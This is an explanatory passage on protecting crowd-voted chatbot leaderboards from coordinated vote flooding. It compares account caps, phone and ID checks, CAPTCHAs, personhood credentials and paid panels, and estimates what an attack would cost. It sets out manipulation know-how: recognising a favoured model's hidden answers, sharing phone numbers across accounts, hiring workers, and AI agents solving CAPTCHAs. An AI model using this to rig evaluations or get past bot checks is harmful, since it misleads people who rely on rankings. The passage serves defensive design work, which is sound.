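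An organiser can reduce this risk by storing scrambled versions of addresses, deleting them after a fixed period and letting only a few staff see them next to the questions. But the more it hides or deletes, the less outsiders can check. Someone who sees only the published votes can't tell whether 500 removed votes came from linked accounts. An independent auditor could examine the private records and report whether the organiser applied its rules equally to every model.

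Flagged users also need a way to appeal. If reviewing an account takes five minutes, checking all 1,180 flags in the base-rate example would take about 98 hours. The organiser could begin with the accounts that have the most votes, since they affect the ranking most. The organiser should tell users the general reason for a flag, such as repeated questions, without revealing the exact threshold. On a site without logins, the organiser may have no way to contact flagged users, so a student whose university network shares one IP address might never learn that the arena had ignored her votes.

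### Real people who coordinate openly

Fans who follow a public appeal for votes may use one account each and break no rule, so a test for Sybil accounts should clear them. The organiser needs a separate policy for such groups, which could allow invitations to take part but forbid instructions to vote for a particular model. Under that policy, a teacher could ask students to compare answers, but a company could not tell its staff to vote for its own model.

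Because an arena hides the models' names, an organiser can also check how a group votes. Suppose model T normally wins half its battles, and visitors who arrive through a fan club's link cast 400 votes in T's battles. If they judge like everyone else, T should win about 45% to 55% of those votes. A result of 52% would give no reason to exclude them, while 75% would suggest that many of them recognise T's answers. Different tastes or questions that suit T could also explain the higher result, so the organiser should compare these visitors with others who asked about the same subjects in the same language.

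The organiser could invite teachers and fan clubs to register their events in advance, then label the votes from those events and publish the ranking with and without them. Registration would protect a class from a false accusation, but it wouldn't reveal a campaign organised in a private chat.

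## Which limits work, and what do they cost honest participants?

Limits on participants can make a flood much more expensive, but none stops an adversary with enough money. Lifetime caps on accounts and rules against reused questions can raise an attacker's costs the most. They can also restrict honest people who reach the cap or want to ask a common question.

### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of a voting campaign:

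cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of actions the campaign needs, and m is the most that one account may take. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, because nobody can buy part of an account. One account costs c_account, and one action costs c_action, which could be the fee for getting past an automated check. The last term, c_detector, is the one-time cost of preparing to recognise the favoured model's answers, which the researchers estimate at no more than $440.

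In their simulation, lifting the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 interactions. With no limits, one account could carry out all of them for about $440. A lifetime cap of 50 interactions per account would require 4,120 accounts. If the arena instead required a new question every time, the attacker would have to prepare for each one separately, which would cost about $453,000 at the researchers' estimate of $2.20 per question.

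The cost of 4,120 accounts depends on what the arena requires at sign-up. Many websites text a code to the user's phone, and access to numbers that can receive these codes is for sale on an open market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in 2025, introduced an index of daily prices on this market for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, which runs the index, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

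The table uses the US price. It leaves out the $440 and any charge per action.

| Cap on actions | Accounts needed | Cost of phone codes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a day, over a year | 12 | $3 |
| 50 a day, over 30 days | 138 | $36 |
| 50 in a lifetime | 4,120 | $1,071 |
| 10 in a lifetime | 20,600 | $5,356 |

A daily cap is far weaker than a lifetime cap, because a campaign that runs for several days can reuse the same accounts. If a campaign needs N votes and each account can cast m votes a day, it needs only ⌈N/(mT)⌉ accounts over T days. A year may be too long, since new models and new honest votes keep changing the ranking, but a month is often practical.

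Even the lifetime cap of 50 brings the total to only about $1,500, while a successful campaign in the earlier betting example was worth $25,000.

### Logins and phone checks

Requiring a login stops people who would vote repeatedly from a browser but wouldn't bother to open new accounts. Most honest users can log in easily because they already have an email address or phone number, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that people may use an arena differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone who would ask an anonymous site about a medical problem might not ask after signing in with a work account, and the arena would lose that kind of question.

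An arena that lets people sign in through another company relies on that company's limits on creating accounts. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) found that one phone number could open two Google accounts but only one Amazon account. Facebook accepted an email address instead of a phone number but blocked accounts created in quick succession.

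Phone checks exclude people who have no phone of their own or don't want to share their number. Campaigns can get around the checks with disposable numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that Google, Facebook, banks and governments all sent verification codes to such numbers, and that online services had no effective protection against them. An organiser can block known disposable numbers or ask users to confirm their number again months later, when a temporary one may no longer work. Asking again would also lock out honest people who have changed their number.

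A campaign can also save money by using one number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give a formula for this saving. If a number costs K and supports up to s accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then g accounts cost

K⌈g/s⌉ + gc

instead of g(K + c). Suppose a number costs $2 and supports five accounts, and other costs are 10 cents per account. Buying a separate number for each of 4,120 accounts would cost $8,652, while sharing numbers would cost $2,060. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates which ignore sharing overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

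One recommended defense is to limit how many accounts can share a phone number, which costs nothing extra for a person with one account. Raising the price of numbers can hurt honest users more than attackers. If the price doubled from $2 to $4, an honest person buying a number would pay $2 more, but an attacker using each number for five accounts would pay only 40 cents more per account. However, a strict limit on sharing could exclude family members who use the same phone.

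Identity documents and payment cards cost more to fake. *SoK* (2023), a study of ways to verify online identities, puts a fake ID at about $200 and a fake credit card at $25 to $300. Buying a fake ID for each of 4,120 accounts would cost $824,000. But many people have no suitable document, and many others would refuse to show one just to compare two chatbots. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of age checks on European adult websites, points out that email and SMS checks appeal to both privacy-conscious adults and sellers of verified accounts.

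### Rate limits and limits on influence

A rate limit stops simple scripts and people who vote obsessively. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the limit on normal use, for example the median number of actions per user. A lifetime cap at the median would make attacks expensive, but it could also cut off nearly half of honest users. Since most people cast only a few votes, a higher cap would affect far fewer honest users.

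Limits per internet address work without a login, but they can cut off people who share an address, such as students on a university network. Raising the limit to accommodate them also lets an attacker send more queries from each address. A similar trade-off arises in Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers that hides its users' locations, because it limits how many servers may share an address. Maleki and colleagues estimate that raising this limit from two to eight cut the cost of one type of attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive addresses are relative to servers.

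Another option is to let people vote as often as they like but cap each account's total weight in the score. If the cap is W and someone casts v votes, each vote gets a weight of

min(1, W/v).

If each person's influence is capped at 10 votes, someone who casts 100 votes has the same influence as someone who casts 10. Suppose 1,000 visitors cast three votes each and ten enthusiasts cast 100 each. The enthusiasts have 25% of the influence without the cap and about 3% with it. The cap discards some information, so if all the votes are honest and independent, it increases the margin of error by about 12%.

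A weight cap doesn't exclude anyone, but on its own it is weaker than a cap on questions. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 hostile votes, which 313 accounts could cast at full weight. Each account would have to ask about 660 questions to find the favoured model often enough, and the weight cap wouldn't prevent that. An organiser can combine the weight cap with a generous limit on questions that also counts those that don't lead to a vote.

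### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out every picture of a bus. It stops basic scripts, but AI systems have become much better at solving common types. In May 2025, the best AI agents in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) trailed the human success rate by 53.3 percentage points. By February 2026, leading models solved some older logic puzzles every time and a harder one called Bingo 80% to 90% of the time, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*.

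Checking how a visitor solves a CAPTCHA blocks AI models more effectively than checking only the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 90%. On eight of those types, the researchers also checked whether the clicks and mouse movements fitted the task. Claude's score on these fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 45%. But a model that passes 45% of the time needs only about two tries per success, and newer models may do better.

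New puzzles can restore the gap between people and AI agents for a while. Liu and colleagues designed 27 types of puzzle around skills that AI agents lack, such as tracking objects over time. People solved nearly all of them, while leading agents passed fewer than 10% on the first try. An arena could block visitors who fail many times in a row, which would affect these agents much more than people.

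It is unclear how long such an advantage lasts. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) simulated a year in which a website changed its CAPTCHA images every month to defeat an AI solver. The solver recovered every time. Because the type of puzzle stayed the same, the result doesn't show how the solver would handle entirely new tasks.

Salman and Bicakci list the cost of an earlier AI solver as $2.40 per 100 puzzles. At that price, requiring a CAPTCHA before every question would add about $4,900 to the cost of a campaign of 206,000 interactions, while requiring one before each of the campaign's 3,127 votes would add about $75. A campaign can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so making them harder for AI can't raise the price above what those people charge.

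If honest visitors must solve a ten-second puzzle for each question, they will spend nearly 2,800 hours on puzzles for every million questions. People with poor eyesight or limited use of their hands may be unable to take part. An organiser can reduce the burden by showing puzzles only to visitors whose behaviour looks suspicious, though honest visitors can trigger these checks too.

### Requiring new questions

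Rejecting questions that someone has already asked, or giving them less weight, makes it harder for a campaign to prepare in advance. The $453,000 estimate depends on the arena applying this rule to every question, including those that don't lead to a vote. If the arena checks only questions behind counted votes, a campaign could reuse a question until it led to a vote. The campaign would then need about 3,127 new questions, costing roughly $6,900. The $453,000 estimate is also based on 2024 prices for model answers, so cheaper models would reduce it.

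The rule excludes people whose questions are common. About a quarter of the prompts on Chatbot Arena in late 2024 were not new, so the rule could have affected a large share of honest votes. It would also make the sample less realistic, because many people do ask chatbots the same things. Campaigns can evade a simple rule by rewording a question, but a stricter rule against similar questions would exclude more honest visitors.

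As noted earlier, such a rule doesn't help if a model's text carries a hidden mark. Some arenas choose the questions themselves, but this may not be enough either. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, could tell which of 19 models had drawn a picture from a description with about 87% accuracy, even when they didn't choose the description. They concluded that changing the descriptions regularly would give only limited protection.

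### Proving that each account belongs to a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by scanning their iris or seeing them in person. The holder can then show a website a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that they have a valid credential which reveals nothing else about them.

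According to *Personhood credentials* (2024), the user can also prove that they have used the credential fewer times than a website allows. An arena could limit each person to 50 actions without knowing anyone's name. A campaign that needs 206,000 actions would then need credentials from 4,120 people.

This approach would stop one person from opening thousands of accounts if the issuer's checks worked. It would exclude people who live far from an issuer, lack the documents it requires or refuse a biometric scan. Campaigns could buy or rent other people's credentials. If an arena accepted credentials from several issuers, one person might also get one from each. Accepting only one issuer would prevent that, but would let that issuer decide who may vote.

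A credential also can't show who is using it. Its owner could let software ask the 50 questions and cast the votes.

### Why hired people defeat account limits

Limits on accounts can at best ensure that each account belongs to a different person who takes part at a human pace. A campaign that hires real people meets both conditions. For this reason, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calls it almost unfeasible to stop an adversary with unlimited resources.

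Suppose a campaign hires people at $10 an hour and each interaction takes one minute. The 206,000 interactions would take about 3,400 hours and cost $34,000 in wages. A lifetime cap of 50 actions would require 4,120 people, each working for 50 minutes. Tightening the cap to 10 would mainly make recruitment harder, since the campaign would need 20,600 people for ten minutes each but would pay the same total wages.

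Marketplaces for small online jobs already make it easy to recruit people to create accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid workers $251.90, or about 11 cents per account, to create and hand over 2,290 YouTube accounts. Because real people had created them, methods that look for accounts made by one person would probably have missed them. The client didn't accept accounts for which YouTube had asked for a phone number, so even a weak check would have made the job harder.

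Hired voters might be able to promote a model while voting honestly. As in strategic prompting, they could ask questions that suit the model and give their real opinions, so an arena would have no false votes to find.

The limits still deter people with less to gain. A gambler who expects to make $25,000 would lose money by spending $34,000 on wages, but a large AI company could easily afford that. Such a company would also have to keep thousands of workers quiet, and one leaked job advertisement could expose the campaign.

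### Keeping the service running

A flood can also make an evaluation slow or expensive without changing any votes. Limiting the number of questions is a poor way to prevent this, because some take far more computation to answer than others. A greeting might need 50 tokens from each of two models, while a request for a long program might need 20,000. Fifty questions could therefore use from 5,000 to 2 million tokens.

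A quota on computing cost, such as 100,000 tokens a day, limits the bill more directly. A participant could send 1,000 greetings but request only two long programs. Honest programmers would reach the limit quickly, so the arena's sample would shift towards short questions. The organiser can reduce this bias by setting separate quotas for programming and general chat.

A fair queue, which takes one question from each account in turn, protects ordinary visitors from a single heavy user. Suppose an arena can handle 100 questions a minute, and one account sends 10,000 at once, just before 100 visitors send one each. In a first-come, first-served queue, the visitors would wait at least 100 minutes. With a fair queue, the arena could answer them all in about a minute. But a campaign with 4,120 accounts could still make them wait up to 42 minutes, so the protection also depends on how hard it is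 to open accounts.

Another approach makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation before sending a question. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of this idea for email, which concluded that it wouldn't stop spam because spammers could use thousands of hijacked computers, and a calculation large enough to deter them would also burden honest senders. Maleki and colleagues also cite newer methods under which honest users do much less computation than the attacker during a major attack.

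An organiser can protect the official result by reserving capacity for it. If the set of questions is fixed, the official test can run on separate servers while the public page slows down or closes. This costs more because some servers may sit idle when there is no flood.

Reserved capacity is harder to arrange in an arena because the public's questions are the test. The organiser could give priority to established accounts during a flood, but newcomers would be missing from the sample. Removing expensive models from the site would save money, but it would change which models are compared.

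### What Arena says it does

Arena's April 30 policy (2026) mostly covers models, not voters. A developer can't pause or stop the test of a public model once it begins. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if its developer withdraws access within 30 days of launch.

A later, undated version of Arena's policy keeps these rules and adds stricter conditions for listing. Models must now be "first-party foundation models" available worldwide. Neither version sets a maximum number of votes per account, requires a login or describes checks for fraud. Arena may still use all of these measures without disclosing them.

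How models are chosen for battles also affects how many questions and accounts an attack needs. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a model appeared more often if its score was high or uncertain. Under both 2026 versions, public models are typically equally likely to appear, with some adjustments. The April version gives more frequent battles for new or leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the later version omits it. If a model appeared in one battle in five, casting 3,127 votes would take about 15,600 questions instead of 206,000. With a lifetime cap of 50 actions per account, the attack would need 313 accounts instead of 4,120.

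More is known about Arena's earlier security measures. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reported in 2025 that the site already had rate limits, bot protection from Cloudflare and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Members of the Chatbot Arena team helped write the paper, so this wasn't an independent check.

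Outsiders have tested only parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues got their program past Arena's bot detection in October 2024, before Arena added some of its defences. Singh and colleagues examined how often Arena showed and removed different companies' models, and asked Arena to document removals. Arena now says it keeps a public list of models retired from battles.

Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard with public data, but it releases only a fraction of what it collects. It has said it shared prompts, votes and model pairings but not full conversation logs, partly for privacy. Outsiders can use this data to check the scoring method, but not to reproduce the full ranking or measure how many fraudulent votes Arena catches.

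### Open crowd, verified crowd or panel

An organiser who can't make an open arena safe enough can restrict who votes. One option is a verified crowd, which anyone can join after proving they are a real person. Another is a panel that the organiser recruits and usually pays.

The best argument for an open crowd is realism. Visitors ask questions that no organiser would think of, in many languages, and judge the answers by their own needs. They also vote for free, so an arena can test hundreds of models. But an open crowd is also the easiest to flood, and its members may differ from most people who use chatbots.

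Verifying voters keeps much of the variety of an open crowd while making it harder for one person to vote thousands of times. It suits an arena with many committed users, who have a reason to complete the check. The burden on honest participants is moderate, but those who drop out may ask different questions from those who stay. A campaign can still recruit real people, so the organiser also needs rules about coordination.

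A panel gives the organiser the most control. The organiser can choose members who match the population of interest, train them and assign their questions. An attacker can't gain influence by opening more accounts, and would have to bribe or mislead panel members. For an evaluation that decides which chatbot a hospital will use, a panel of doctors and nurses may be far more informative than a million anonymous votes.

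Panels are expensive. If each member earns $20 an hour and judges 12 pairs of answers in that time, a comparison costs about $1.67. Giving each of 300 models 1,000 comparisons would take 150,000 comparisons, since each involves two models, and cost $250,000. A small panel also gives each member a lot of influence. If 200 people shared this work equally, ten bribed members would control 5% of the votes.

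The choice of panel can also change the result. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites research showing that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated computer-generated text very differently than school teachers did.

Organisers can also let an open crowd supply the questions and have a panel judge answers to a random sample of them. About 5,000 comparisons would be enough to check a close contest between a few leading models, and at $1.67 each they would cost about $8,300. False votes by the crowd would not affect the panel's result, but a flood of similar questions could still distort the sample unless the organisers fixed the share of each topic.
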